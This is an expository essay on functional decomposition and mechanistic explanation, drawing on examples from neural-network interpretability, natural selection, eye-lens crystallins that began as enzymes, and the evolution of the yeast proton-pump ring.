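# Functional decomposition and mechanistic explanation in evolved and trained systems

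## Functions, mechanisms and how each is explained

A functional decomposition splits a system's overall task into simpler sub-tasks that would together accomplish it. A mechanistic explanation accounts for the system's behaviour by describing its actual parts, what they do and how they fit together. In machines that people design, the sub-tasks usually correspond to parts, because engineers tend to divide the task first and then make or buy a part for each sub-task. Animals, trained neural networks and artificially evolved circuits were not built this way, so it is an open question whether we can learn how they work from knowing what they are for.

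### One machine, explained twice

The neuroscientists Bassett and Bertolero (2019), in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, use a dirt bike, a motorcycle built to cross dirt, as their example of a mechanism. A functional decomposition might divide that task into producing a turning force, carrying the force to the rear wheel, and making the wheel grip the ground. Someone could write this list without seeing the bike, but a mechanistic explanation requires examining its parts. Combustion in the motor drives the crankshaft, which turns a front sprocket. A chain carries the force to a rear sprocket, and the force then passes through the hub, spokes and rim to a tyre whose knobs grip the dirt. A mechanic can use this account to find faults. If the front sprocket spins and the rear one does not, the chain has probably broken and the motor is probably fine. The list of sub-tasks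 doesn't help locate this fault, because it also fits a bike with a drive shaft or an electric motor.

The standard philosophical account of functional decomposition comes from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), which distinguishes two ways of explaining a capacity. A general law directly explains some capacities. For example, a submerged object floats up if it weighs less than the water it displaces, largely regardless of its inner organisation. Other capacities need analysis, which breaks the capacity into simpler capacities of the system or its parts and shows that exercising these in a certain order, one that a flow chart could set out, amounts to exercising the original capacity. Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line, which can make its product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks come in the right sequence. Biologists proceed similarly when they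 split an organism into circulatory, digestive and nervous systems, split those into organs, and continue until ordinary physiology can explain what the parts do.

On Cummins's definition, a part x has the function of φ-ing in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the capacity of s to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and A adequately explains how s can ψ partly by citing that capacity of x. For a bicycle, x could be the chain, φ carrying force between the sprockets, and ψ accelerating. On this view, a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system.

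*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. This is one of the three definitions that philosophers cite most often, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. Entities are things such as sprockets or receptor molecules, and activities are what they do, such as pulling or binding. When one nerve cell signals to another chemically, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and so change its voltage. Such a description should account for every step. In a diagram that reads A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can say what that activity is, the step is still unexplained. The description has to stop at whatever the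 field regards as unproblematic, which is why neurobiologists rarely go on to quantum mechanics.

A mechanism includes only the parts of an object that help produce the behaviour being explained. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* gives the example of a car, whose engine, accelerator and fuel tank belong to the mechanism by which it speeds up, while its mud-flaps and windscreen wipers do not. So mechanistic explanation, too, begins with choosing a behaviour to explain.

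### Two meanings of "function"

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Nearly everyone calls the pumping the heart's function and the sound a by-product, but they can have quite different reasons.

A causal-role function, in Cummins's sense, is what a part now contributes to a capacity of the whole system. Pumping counts as the heart's function because people usually want to analyse how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and waste around the body, and that analysis cites pumping. Making noise could also be a function of the heart, if a psychologist explained some disposition by the heart's regular thump. Cummins did want to exclude the trivial case in which someone "analyses" the noise of the whole circulatory system into the noises of its organs. He argued that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the sub-capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain, differ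 from it in kind, and need a complex organisation to produce it. Analysing a noise into smaller noises does badly on all three criteria. He admitted that the criteria give a sliding scale and no sharp line.

A trait's selected-effect function is the past effect for which natural selection favoured or preserved it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants and hearts of that kind spread as a result. The sound hearts make is not their function, because it was only a by-product of what was selected.

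Cummins denied that a function could explain why a natural part is present. He was arguing against the philosophers Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who had tried to deduce a part's presence from its function. The deduction fails because something else could perform the same function. An artificial pump can circulate blood in place of a heart, and clearing waste is a function of a person's left kidney even though the right one could do it alone. A sundial's pointer is there "because it casts a shadow" only in the sense that somebody put it there for that reason, which is not true of natural parts such as hearts.

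That last step looks too quick. The pumping of ancestral hearts helped bring this heart about, even though its own pumping could not have, and that is an ordinary causal history. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) also objects to Cummins's claim that history is irrelevant. It grants that functional analysis chiefly explains present capacities, but argues that his claim misrepresented how evolutionary explanations use functions. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, went further, arguing that selected functions can have a place even in physiologists' accounts of how bodies and brains operate, although such functions are not themselves causes in that operation.

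Finding out how something works relies mostly on the causal-role notion of function. The two kinds of function can also differ for the same trait. A trait may have acquired a new use since selection first favoured it (exaptation), or it may have become common by chance (genetic drift) or through inheritance alongside a favoured gene variant (genetic hitchhiking). In such cases, adaptationists, who explain traits chiefly as solutions that natural selection produced for particular problems, risk wrongly inferring that a trait was selected for its present use.

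### From a task to the parts that do it

How do researchers get from a list of sub-tasks to a mechanism? The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treated it in 1993 as reverse engineering, with decomposition and localisation as the main methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies their procedure to neural networks ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence). In outline it goes like this:

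1. Researchers fix the phenomenon: they say what the system does and under what conditions.
2. They split the task into sub-tasks, on the assumption that the behaviour results from these.
3. They split the system into physical parts, going by features such as size, shape and position.
4. They match sub-tasks to parts. This step is localisation, and it carries a commitment, because the researchers now owe a demonstration that something in the system really performs each sub-task.
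5. They revise either list when the match fails. Sometimes they also rebuild what they have found as a working model, which Bechtel called recomposition.

The discovery of how cells make proteins, which Machamer and colleagues retell, shows why the last step is needed. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a particular order, so the cell has to supply energy, join the amino acids and get the order right. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a scheme with a source of energy and a site for the joining, small cell particles then called microsomes, but no step that put the amino acids in order. James Watson proposed such a step in 1954. In his scheme, the molecule RNA contains holes of different shapes, and each kind of amino acid drops into the hole it fits. This was plausible and consistent with the evidence that RNA took part. Then in 1958 Belozersky and Spirin found that the RNA of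 ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA sits, has a very similar sequence of bases from species to species, although the DNA differs greatly. Holes so alike could hardly produce such different proteins. The ordering turned out to depend on messenger RNA, a copy of the DNA sequence. Its bases pair with those of smaller RNA molecules that each deliver one amino acid, and the ribosome is a general-purpose site where these meet.

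Biologists were right from the start that something had to order the amino acids, but they assigned this sub-task to the wrong part and the wrong kind of activity. They thought the amino acids fit into holes, whereas the cell relies on weak chemical bonds. With a correct functional decomposition, they knew what to look for but still had to find it.

The procedure also has a precondition, which Herbert Simon described in 1969 as near-decomposability. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it by strength of interaction: the things inside a component affect one another more, or more intensely, than they affect things outside it. These interactions can be shown in a table with a row and a column for every element of the system, where each cell holds a number for how strongly one element affects another. In a nearly decomposable system, one can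 order the elements so that the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal and the numbers elsewhere are small. Each block is a component, and a researcher can study it for a while as though the rest of the system were not changing. Modularity is the degree to which one can change or study parts separately without disturbing the others. If large numbers fill the whole table, localisation fails. The list of sub-tasks may still correctly describe what gets done, but no separate part does any one of them.

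The usual test of a match is ablation, which means disabling a part to see what changes. Biologists call it a lesion when they damage tissue and a knockout when they disable a gene. Ablation can suggest that a part performs a function it doesn't, or miss a function it does perform. Bassett and Bertolero give the example of a dirt bike whose rear wheel stops when the chain breaks. This shows that the wheel needs the chain, but not that the chain generates the force. Similarly, a damaged brain region may lie upstream of the region that performs the computation. Bassett and Bertolero recommend combining ablation with other evidence, such as the chain's speed rising and falling with the wheel's. Cummins's kidneys illustrate the opposite error. When one is removed, the blood stays clean, although that kidney was clearing waste before its removal.

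It helps to know what sort of fact an explanation states. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can describe the same mechanism. For a device that adds, the computational level specifies the mathematical function it computes, which is the sum of two numbers. The algorithmic level gives the steps, such as counting up from the first number one unit at a time, or adding column by column and carrying. The implementation level describes what carries out the steps, such as brass wheels, transistors or nerve cells. Marr held that one can work on the computational level independently of implementation details, while others have insisted on the reverse. Either way, knowing that a device adds is not enough to determine its algorithm, and knowing its algorithm is not enough to determine its hardware.

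### Whether a functional analysis is an unfinished mechanism

Cummins and the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that functional analysis explains things in its own right, and that psychologists could pursue it without waiting for neuroscience. Barberis divides this received view into two theses, that functional analysis differs in kind from mechanistic explanation and that each is autonomous from the other. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver attacked the second thesis by arguing against the first.

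They argue that a functional analysis is incomplete because it names sub-tasks but omits the components that perform them. Since a sub-task happens only if something performs it, the analysis already implies those components, and adding them turns it into a mechanistic explanation. Until then it is a "mechanism sketch", a term from Machamer and colleagues for a description that still contains black boxes. Piccinini, announcing the paper in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, described functional analyses as "just elliptical mechanistic explanations".

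The best-known reply appeals to multiple realisability, which means that quite different structures can perform the same function. Chains, belts and drive shafts can all carry force to a bike's rear wheel. A generalisation about carrying force covers all three, but a description of the chain would miss it. Critics conclude that functional facts can be more stable than structural ones, and that there can be good reason to leave structure out of an explanation. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) reviews the exchange, including an answer from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Kim argued that a generalisation over functions is untrustworthy when the underlying structures differ, and he used jade as an example. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and resist deformation in similar ways but have different causal powers, so what holds of samples of one need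 not hold of the other.

Rumana partly agrees with both sides. She accepts that the functions behind a general type of behaviour may be stable where the structures are not, in which case the analysis can leave out structure. For one particular behaviour of one particular organism, stability across individuals is irrelevant, and a complete explanation ought to include the parts. But she allows that narrower questions about such a behaviour can be answered without them, as in Saul Sternberg's 1969 memory experiment. Participants saw a list of numbers, waited, saw a test number and said whether it had been on the list. They answered equally fast whether it had been or not. If they had stopped searching at the first match, the "yes" answers would have been faster on average, so Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time. That explains why neither answer took longer, without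 any reference to neurons.

A functional analysis can explain something before anyone has found the parts. Much of the remaining dispute is about classification. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver argue for a claim about what functional analyses are from premises about what they ought to be. In Rumana's view, the dispute ultimately depends on whether tasks can be defined independently of the mechanisms that perform them. This matters less than the literature suggests for someone who wants to understand a particular animal or network, because Cummins's own definition requires the part to have the capacity that the analysis ascribes to it. An elegant set of sub-tasks can therefore be false of the system being studied, even if it would do the job well, and behaviour alone will not always reveal that.

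### Neural networks and their parts

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, written as numbers, into an output using many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces any negative total with zero. People choose how the units are arranged, but training sets the weights, which hold what the network has learned. Large language models have billions of weights.

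Training sets those. A programmer defines a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. For every weight the computer then works out the gradient: how much the loss would rise if that weight were slightly larger. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way,

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient 0.2 and the learning rate 0.1, the new value is 0.48. Training repeats this for all the weights together, over batch after batch.

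Most language models are transformers, whose distinctive component is the attention head. A transformer processes text as a sequence of words or pieces of words. At each position, an attention head calculates how much weight to give each earlier position, then combines information from them according to those weights. Each layer has several heads in parallel. Researchers ablate a head by setting its output to zero or to its average value, then measure how the model's answers change. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

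Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such circuits, follows Bechtel and Richardson's procedure fairly closely. Rabiza cites work from 2021 in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied curve-detecting units in an image-recognition network, worked out the algorithm they implement, and set about rebuilding it from scratch in a new network. This is recomposition, a stricter check than ablation because the rebuilt circuit has to detect curves itself.

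A neural network is harder to divide into parts than a bike, which comes apart at the bolts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network's obvious structural pieces (neurons, weights, attention heads) often don't match any single meaningful role, so researchers look for patterns spread across many neurons. Williams and colleagues also doubt that each network has a single correct decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to work top-down from a behaviour or bottom-up from the components.

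### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a system based on how well it performs, without assigning sub-tasks to its parts. Both make small changes to what already exists, so the outcome depends on the starting point and the route, and both keep arrangements that perform well whether or not a person could understand them. Organisms and trained networks therefore raise the same doubt about functional decomposition. Either process may produce a system whose parts handle distinct sub-tasks, but neither guarantees it.

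The resemblance thins out on closer inspection. Selection needs a population whose members differ, and it needs inheritance. What it changes is the frequency of gene variants. If a variant has frequency p, its carriers leave f offspring on average and the whole population leaves f̄, then, chance and mutation aside, the frequency in the next generation is

p′ = p · f / f̄.

If 10 per cent of a population carries a variant, and carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring than the rest, the variant rises to about 10.4 per cent in the next generation. Selection makes the variant more common without improving any individual. By contrast, gradient descent ordinarily changes the weights of a single network directly.

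Evolution and training also differ in how changes arise. Mutations occur without regard to what would help the organism, and selection filters them afterwards. Gradient descent calculates a helpful direction for each weight before changing it, whereas an organism's genes succeed or fail largely together, through the reproduction of the whole organism. Training involves chance, in the random starting weights and the order of the examples, but it has no exact counterpart to drift or hitchhiking. A programmer specifies the loss, while reproductive success depends on surroundings that change, partly because other organisms are evolving. Genes act through the development of a body, whereas training directly adjusts the weights that do the computing.

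Strictly speaking, a component of a trained network has no selected-effect function, because no natural selection took place. It may have something similar if training built up or preserved the component because it lowered the loss. Showing this would require evidence from the course of training, since examining the finished network reveals only what the component contributes now.

Artificial evolution has variation and inheritance, like natural evolution, and an explicit score, like training. An engineer keeps a population of candidate circuits or programs, scores each on a task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats.

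## Eye-lens proteins that began as enzymes

Crystallins are the proteins that fill the lens of an animal's eye. They make up 80 to 90 per cent of the lens's water-soluble protein, according to Piatigorsky's 1998 review *Gene Sharing in Lens and Cornea*. Protein concentration changes from the centre of the lens to its edge, and this gradient bends light. The lens stays clear because the crystallins pack so evenly that little light scatters. Biologists generally regarded them as inert building material until the 1980s, when several turned out to be enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. The same animals use these enzymes for ordinary metabolism in other organs.

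Crystallins make a good test of functional decomposition, because hardly anyone disputes what the lens does or what these proteins contribute to it.

### Matching lens proteins to enzymes

Nearly all vertebrate lenses contain α-, β- and γ-crystallins. Many species also have other crystallins, such as ε-crystallin and δ-crystallin in the duck.

A computer comparison matched the amino-acid sequences of some fragments of duck ε-crystallin to lactate dehydrogenase B, the heart's version of an enzyme that helps cells get energy from sugar. *The enzyme lactate dehydrogenase as a structural protein* (1987) reported that ε-crystallin works as this enzyme and appears identical to the duck's own version of it. *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins* recounts that fragments from duck heart and duck lens differed at only two amino acids, which had changed chemically with age in the much older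 lens protein. The heart and lens proteins could still have come from two nearly identical genes, but Hendriks, Mulders and colleagues (1988), in *Duck lens epsilon-crystallin and lactate dehydrogenase B4 are identical*, found that the duck has only one such gene, which is far more active in the lens than metabolism requires. In one hummingbird, the enzyme makes up more than 40 per cent of the lens's soluble protein.

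δ-crystallin, which is abundant in the lenses of most birds and reptiles, was a looser match. It resembles argininosuccinate lyase, an enzyme that splits a larger molecule to make the amino acid arginine. The two share about 70 per cent of their amino acids, according to *The interaction of Glu294 at the subunit interface*. In *Gene sharing by delta-crystallin and argininosuccinate lyase*, Piatigorsky, O'Brien and colleagues (1988) tested whether the lens protein could still act as the enzyme. Duck δ-crystallin had "enormously high" activity and chicken δ-crystallin had much less. Even crude extract of duck lens had a quarter of the activity of the purified human enzyme.

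### One gene with two jobs, or two genes

Ducks and chickens both have two δ-crystallin genes, side by side, but use them differently. Their proteins, δ1 and δ2, are 94 per cent identical in ducks and 91 per cent identical in chickens, but only δ2 works as an enzyme. A duck's lens contains plenty of both, while a chicken's contains mostly δ1. Part of the difference in activity between the two proteins comes from position 89 in the chain, where δ2 has the amino acid histidine and δ1 has glutamine. When researchers made the same histidine-to-glutamine substitution in the human enzyme, it lost over 90 per cent of its activity.

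Piatigorsky and colleagues used the term "gene sharing" for a case in which one gene's product does two different jobs. Sharing can create a conflict, since any mutation that improves the protein for the lens also changes the enzyme elsewhere. Lactate dehydrogenase normally has a bulky amino acid at position 118, which forms a bump on the protein's surface. In most species that use the enzyme as a crystallin, glycine, which is much smaller, has replaced that amino acid and the one at position 114. These replacements flatten the surface, which probably stops the proteins from sticking together in the crowded lens. The flattening has no evident benefit for the enzyme, but a duck's heart has the altered version too, because the same gene makes the protein in both tissues.

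Swifts and hummingbirds have kept the original amino acids. *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins* suggests that these birds use energy so fast that they can't tolerate even a slightly worse enzyme. Their lenses also contain little or no δ-crystallin, perhaps because it interacts badly with the unmodified protein. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on two traits occurring together in two related species, and nobody has shown it directly.

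Duplication resolves the conflict, because one copy can remain an enzyme while the other adapts to the lens. Piatigorsky argues that δ-crystallin took on its lens role before its gene duplicated, whereas biologists had commonly assumed that duplication must come first. Both chicken genes contain a stretch of DNA that drives high activity in lens cells, and the gene for the working enzyme is more active in the embryonic lens than in any other tissue examined. This makes sense if the ancestral gene already had a role in the lens when it was copied. Wagner (2020) points out in *Information Theory and Exaptation* that a protein can become a crystallin just by having its gene switched on in a new place.

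### What bending light explains

Because the lens must bend light and stay clear, crystallins have to dissolve at very high concentrations without clumping. They also have to last, since the lens keeps its proteins for a long time. These requirements help explain the flat patch on the duck's lactate dehydrogenase. Someone who studied the enzyme only in the heart would find two odd substitutions in that patch with no metabolic explanation.

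But many proteins meet the same requirements. Turtle lenses contain large amounts of the enzyme enolase, and squid lenses contain relatives of the enzyme glutathione S-transferase. The chimney swift has no detectable δ-crystallin, while the barn swallow, which hunts in a similar way, has plenty. Wistow, Anderson and Piatigorsky (1990), in *Evidence for neutral and selective processes in the recruitment of enzyme-crystallins*, concluded that some of this variety is neutral, meaning that selection did not favour one protein over another. So we could not work out which proteins are in a lens even from a complete list of what the lens needs.

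The role of argininosuccinate lyase in the lens doesn't explain its active site, the part of an enzyme where the reaction happens. The protein has four chains, and each active site lies in a cleft between three of them, as *Lys-315 at the Interfaces of Diagonal Subunits of δ-Crystallin* describes. Bending light doesn't require a cleft that holds one particular molecule. The cleft is there because of the protein's selected-effect function in metabolism, which is much older than its use in the lens. A researcher who assumed that every feature of a crystallin serves vision would look for an optical purpose that may not exist.

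The enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, which serves as ε-crystallin in the lenses of some birds, binds NADH, a small molecule that absorbs ultraviolet light. *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins* proposes, as one possibility, that the enzyme holds NADH in the lens as an ultraviolet filter. Birds with ε-crystallin mostly hunt over water or in bright light, where ultraviolet glare would be a nuisance, but this is only indirect evidence. If the proposal is right, the binding site has acquired a second use, and its first use still explains its origin.

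Ablating the duck's gene for ε-crystallin would remove an enzyme from the heart as well as a protein from the lens, so researchers could not infer a single function from the resulting damage. Piatigorsky similarly argues that doctors using gene therapy should allow for the possibility that any gene has important roles nobody has recognised.

### Spandrels and exaptations

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) made a general complaint about assigning purposes to traits. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left between rounded arches that support a dome. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, these spaces are a by-product of the arches and the dome, and artists used them for mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect created the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin accused adaptationists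 of the same mistake. Adaptationists, they wrote, divide an organism into separate traits, propose an adaptive story for each one, and allow only trade-offs between competing demands to explain why a trait falls short of the best design. Gould later stressed that he objected to the idea that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, not to natural selection itself.

In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for a trait that organisms have put to a new use. Quanta Magazine's *Evolution as Opportunist* (2013) reports one of their examples, the four limbs of land animals, which first evolved for moving through water. The order and arrangement of the limb bones are therefore an exaptation for walking, while later changes to the bones' shape and to the muscles are adaptations for it.

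The terms "spandrel" and "exaptation" apply to different aspects of ε-crystallin. Selection shaped lactate dehydrogenase as an enzyme, so the protein as a whole is not a spandrel. Its capacity to bend light at high concentration is more like one, because it is a by-product of being a stable, soluble protein. The use of that capacity in the lens is an exaptation. The glycines at positions 114 and 118 look like later adaptations to the lens, which suggests that selection refined the exaptation.

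Gould and Vrba accepted that selection can later modify a co-opted feature for its new use, and that any complex feature contains both exaptations and adaptations. Some biologists think this makes the distinction useless. Greger Larson told Quanta Magazine that "nothing was ever designed for what it is currently used for". Joe Thornton, who studies the evolution of molecules, replied that everything does modify something earlier, but that one can still ask whether natural selection produced a given activity. Crystallins support Thornton's view, at least where related species preserve enough of the history. Biologists can compare the sequences position by position and tell which features are as old as the enzyme and which appeared only in animals that use it in the lens. They can rarely separate the old from the new so clearly in feathers and limbs.

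### What adaptationists are committed to

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr answered Gould and Lewontin in 1983. He defended starting from the question of what a trait is for, and called their alternatives "simply legitimate forms" of the adaptationist programme because, he argued, they all ultimately depended on natural selection. This does not seem to cover their first alternative, evolution by pure chance, but it works better for the others, such as a trait that spreads because it is tied to another trait that selection favours. Queller (1995) thought that Mayr and others had dealt with Gould and Lewontin's arguments, and attributed their paper's continuing appeal to its rhetoric.

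Part of the trouble is that "adaptationism" can mean three things, which Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, sets out before questioning whether they are really separate:

- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about the world, that natural selection is the most powerful cause of evolution or that most traits are adaptations.
- Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers, that they should begin by treating a trait as an adaptation even if it later proves not to be one.
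- Explanatory adaptationism is a judgement of importance, that the fit between organisms and their surroundings is the big question in evolutionary biology and selection is the big answer.

One can consistently accept any of these without the others, but Novick argues that the first two depend on the third for their justification. The best-known test of the empirical claim, from Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, counts selection as a sufficient explanation of a trait if a model that includes only selection predicts the outcome about as well as one that adds chance, migration and other factors. But a small, partly isolated group could drift by chance through a stage of lower fitness. Selection could then take the group to a better design than the old one, and migrants could spread that design to everyone else. The selection-only model would correctly predict that the fittest available design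 wins, but it wouldn't explain how that design became available, because that took chance.

Novick thinks this leaves the empirical adaptationist with two options. One is to claim only that selection explains which of the available variants won, but biologists who stress chance or developmental constraints can agree with that. The other is to claim without qualification that selection explains the trait. That makes the question of how the variants became available secondary, which is explanatory adaptationism again. The methodological version faces the same choice. Asking first what a trait is for may be a good way to find out what selection did, but it is the best way to begin studying evolution in general only if selection's role is the most important thing to find out. On Novick's reading of Mayr's reply, Mayr could absorb the alternatives into his own programme because he already took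 adaptation to be the main question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who also defended asking what traits are for, had a reason from outside biology to give adaptation priority. He regarded it as theism's last line of defence, so explaining it naturally mattered for secularism.

Novick's conclusion depends partly on her counting a view as adaptationist only if it excludes the traditional rivals. She herself compares her argument to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy. Without that restriction, the two modest claims survive, and they are the useful ones for understanding a particular protein. Selection can explain why glycine spread at position 118. Asking what ε-crystallin is for also helps, though researchers discovered that it is an enzyme by comparing sequences.

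### How often unselected capacities arise

Crystallins and feathers show that exaptation happens, but striking examples can't show how common it is. Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, tried to measure the potential for exaptation in metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the materials of a cell. They asked whether a network that lets a cell live on one food, such as glucose, usually also lets it live on others that played no part in the network's selection.

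They started with a model of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which has 1,397 reactions, and changed it one swap at a time. Each swap added a reaction at random from a list of 5,906 known ones, then deleted another at random. If the deletion left the network unable to live on glucose, the program rejected it and tried a different one. To decide whether a network was viable, the program looked for a set of reaction rates v that satisfied

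S·v = 0, with a ≤ v ≤ b,

and gave the highest output of cell material. The table S lists how much of each compound every reaction uses or makes, so the equation requires the network to consume each internal compound as fast as it produces it. The limits a and b bound the rates. A viable network had to make all 63 of the essential building blocks of *E. coli* with glucose as its only source of carbon. After 5,000 swaps, enough to erase the resemblance to *E. coli*, they saved the network, and they repeated this until they had 500.

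Barve and Wagner then tested each of the 500 networks on 49 other carbon sources. Of these networks, 96 per cent could live on at least one other source, and the average was 4.86. Different networks could use different sources, and together they could use 44 of the 49. Barve and Wagner repeated the procedure with each of the other sources in place of glucose. Networks selected on acetate could use 9.75 others on average, and those selected on adenosine only 0.27. Chemical closeness explained some of these results, though less than one might expect. Glucose-6-phosphate is one reaction away from glucose, yet 23 per cent of the glucose networks could not live on it because they processed glucose by another route.

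Larger networks had more unselected capacities, possibly because they have spare reactions, but networks without spare reactions can have such capacities too. Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, studied a smaller system in which they could examine every possible combination of 51 reactions. They picked out the minimal networks, which stop working if they lose any reaction. How many of these could also live on another carbon source depended heavily on the original one, with 154 of the 161 minimal networks for glucose able to do so but only 80 of the 970 for α-ketoglutarate.

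The simulations count capacities that could become exaptations if the food supply changed, so Wagner overstated the result when he told the Santa Fe Institute that "exaptations exceed adaptations several-fold". The ratio also partly reflects the design, which selected networks for growth on one food and tested them on 49. All the networks kept *E. coli*'s machinery for bringing nutrients into the cell, and Barve and Wagner acknowledge that the numbers could be lower without it. They also cite a living example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. When researchers evolved it in the laboratory to grow better on the sugar xylose, it became equally good at using arabinose, a sugar its ancestors could not use.

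## Drift and hitchhiking in yeast

A crystallin is useful in the lens, whatever it did before, but other features have become universal in a species without being useful while they spread. This can happen by chance, through genetic drift, or by hitchhiking, when a feature is inherited along with a favoured gene variant. Baker's yeast is good for studying both because researchers can replace its genes one at a time and follow it in the laboratory for a thousand generations.

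### Chance and population size

A new mutation starts as a single copy. Its first carrier may leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation, so most new mutations soon disappear, including most of the helpful ones. A mutation that spreads until the whole population carries it has become fixed. In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the probability u of this happening, which for a single new copy is

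u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

Here N is the number of breeding individuals, each with two copies of every gene, and e is about 2.718. The selection coefficient s is the proportion by which one copy of the mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring, so s is negative for a harmful mutation. The formula assumes that N stays constant and that a second copy of the mutation adds as much as the first.

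As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/(2N), because the population contains 2N copies of the gene and, without selection, each has the same chance of being the ancestor of all the copies in the distant future. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a better chance of fixation, but even in a large population that chance is only about 2 per cent.

Carriers of a slightly harmful mutation with s = −0.0001 leave one fewer offspring in every 10,000. When N is 1,000, −4Ns is 0.4 and u is about 0.0004, which is 81 per cent of the neutral rate of 0.0005, so the mutation is effectively neutral. When N is 10,000, it fixes at about 7 per cent of the neutral rate for that population size, and when N is 100,000 it practically never fixes.

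A diploid population of size N produces truly neutral mutations in proportion to 2N, but each has a 1/(2N) chance of fixing. The two effects cancel, so neutral changes accumulate at the mutation rate, regardless of population size. Given enough time, even an abundant microbe will collect many changes that selection never favoured.

### A proton pump with an extra part

In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues tested whether such changes could build a machine with more parts. They studied the V-ATPase, a pump that acidifies compartments inside the cell by moving protons (hydrogen ions) into them. The pump includes a rotating ring of proteins, which they describe as having six places. In animals and most other organisms with complex cells, a protein called Vma16 fills one place and five copies of a related protein, Vma3, fill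 the others. In fungi, a third protein, Vma11, takes one of those five places and always sits between Vma16 and a Vma3. If yeast loses any of the three proteins, its pump fails.

Later descriptions give the fungal ring more positions, eight in *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* and ten in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*. Both include one Vma16 and one Vma11. The argument depends on the kinds of protein in the ring rather than the number of copies.

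To find out what extra job the third kind of part does, Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed the ring as it was before that part existed. They compared 139 related proteins from living species, worked out the family tree, and calculated the most probable amino-acid sequences of the ancestors. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from one gene, which duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, about 800 million years ago. The researchers call the protein from before the duplication Anc.3-11, and its two descendants in that fungal ancestor Anc.3 and Anc.11.

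They then put synthetic genes for these proteins into yeast that lacked the modern ones. Yeast without a working pump cannot grow on a medium high in calcium chloride, so growth there shows that the pump works.

| Ancestral protein supplied | Yeast lacking Vma3 | Yeast lacking Vma11 | Yeast lacking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anc.3-11 | grows | grows | grows partially |
| Anc.3 | grows | does not grow | does not grow fully |
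| Anc.11 | does not grow | grows | does not grow fully |
| Anc.3 and Anc.11 | – | – | grows |

Anc.3-11 could do the work of both its descendants, but neither descendant could do the other's. Anc.3-11 and a reconstructed ancestor of Vma16 together restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins, so a ring with two kinds of protein could do the job of the modern ring, which has three.

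The difference lies in how neighbouring proteins fit together. Vma16 has a different surface on each side, and each neighbour must fit the surface it touches. The researchers fused each ancestral protein to one side of Vma16 or the other, which fixed its position in the ring. Anc.3-11 worked on both sides, Anc.3 on only one, and Anc.11 only on the opposite one. Just after the duplication, the two copies were identical, so the cell could have lost either. Then one copy lost its fit with one side of Vma16, and the other lost a fit that the first had kept, so the cell now needed both.

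These losses required few mutations. The branches leading to Anc.3 and Anc.11 contain 25 and 31 amino-acid changes. The researchers introduced the changes conserved in living fungi into Anc.3-11 one at a time. A single change at position 15 left the protein unable to stand in for Vma3, and another at position 22 greatly weakened its ability to stand in for Vma11. Mutations that damage an existing fit are far more common than mutations that create a new ability, so losing abilities is an easy route to a more complicated ring.

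The pump also shows how ablation can mislead. Deleting Vma11 from modern yeast stops the pump, so a researcher might conclude that pumping protons includes a sub-task that only a third kind of protein can do. But Vma11's ancestor filled both Vma11's place in the ring and the places Vma3 now fills. Vma11 has a causal-role function because it completes the ring between Vma16 and Vma3, but nothing about pumping protons requires a separate protein in that place.

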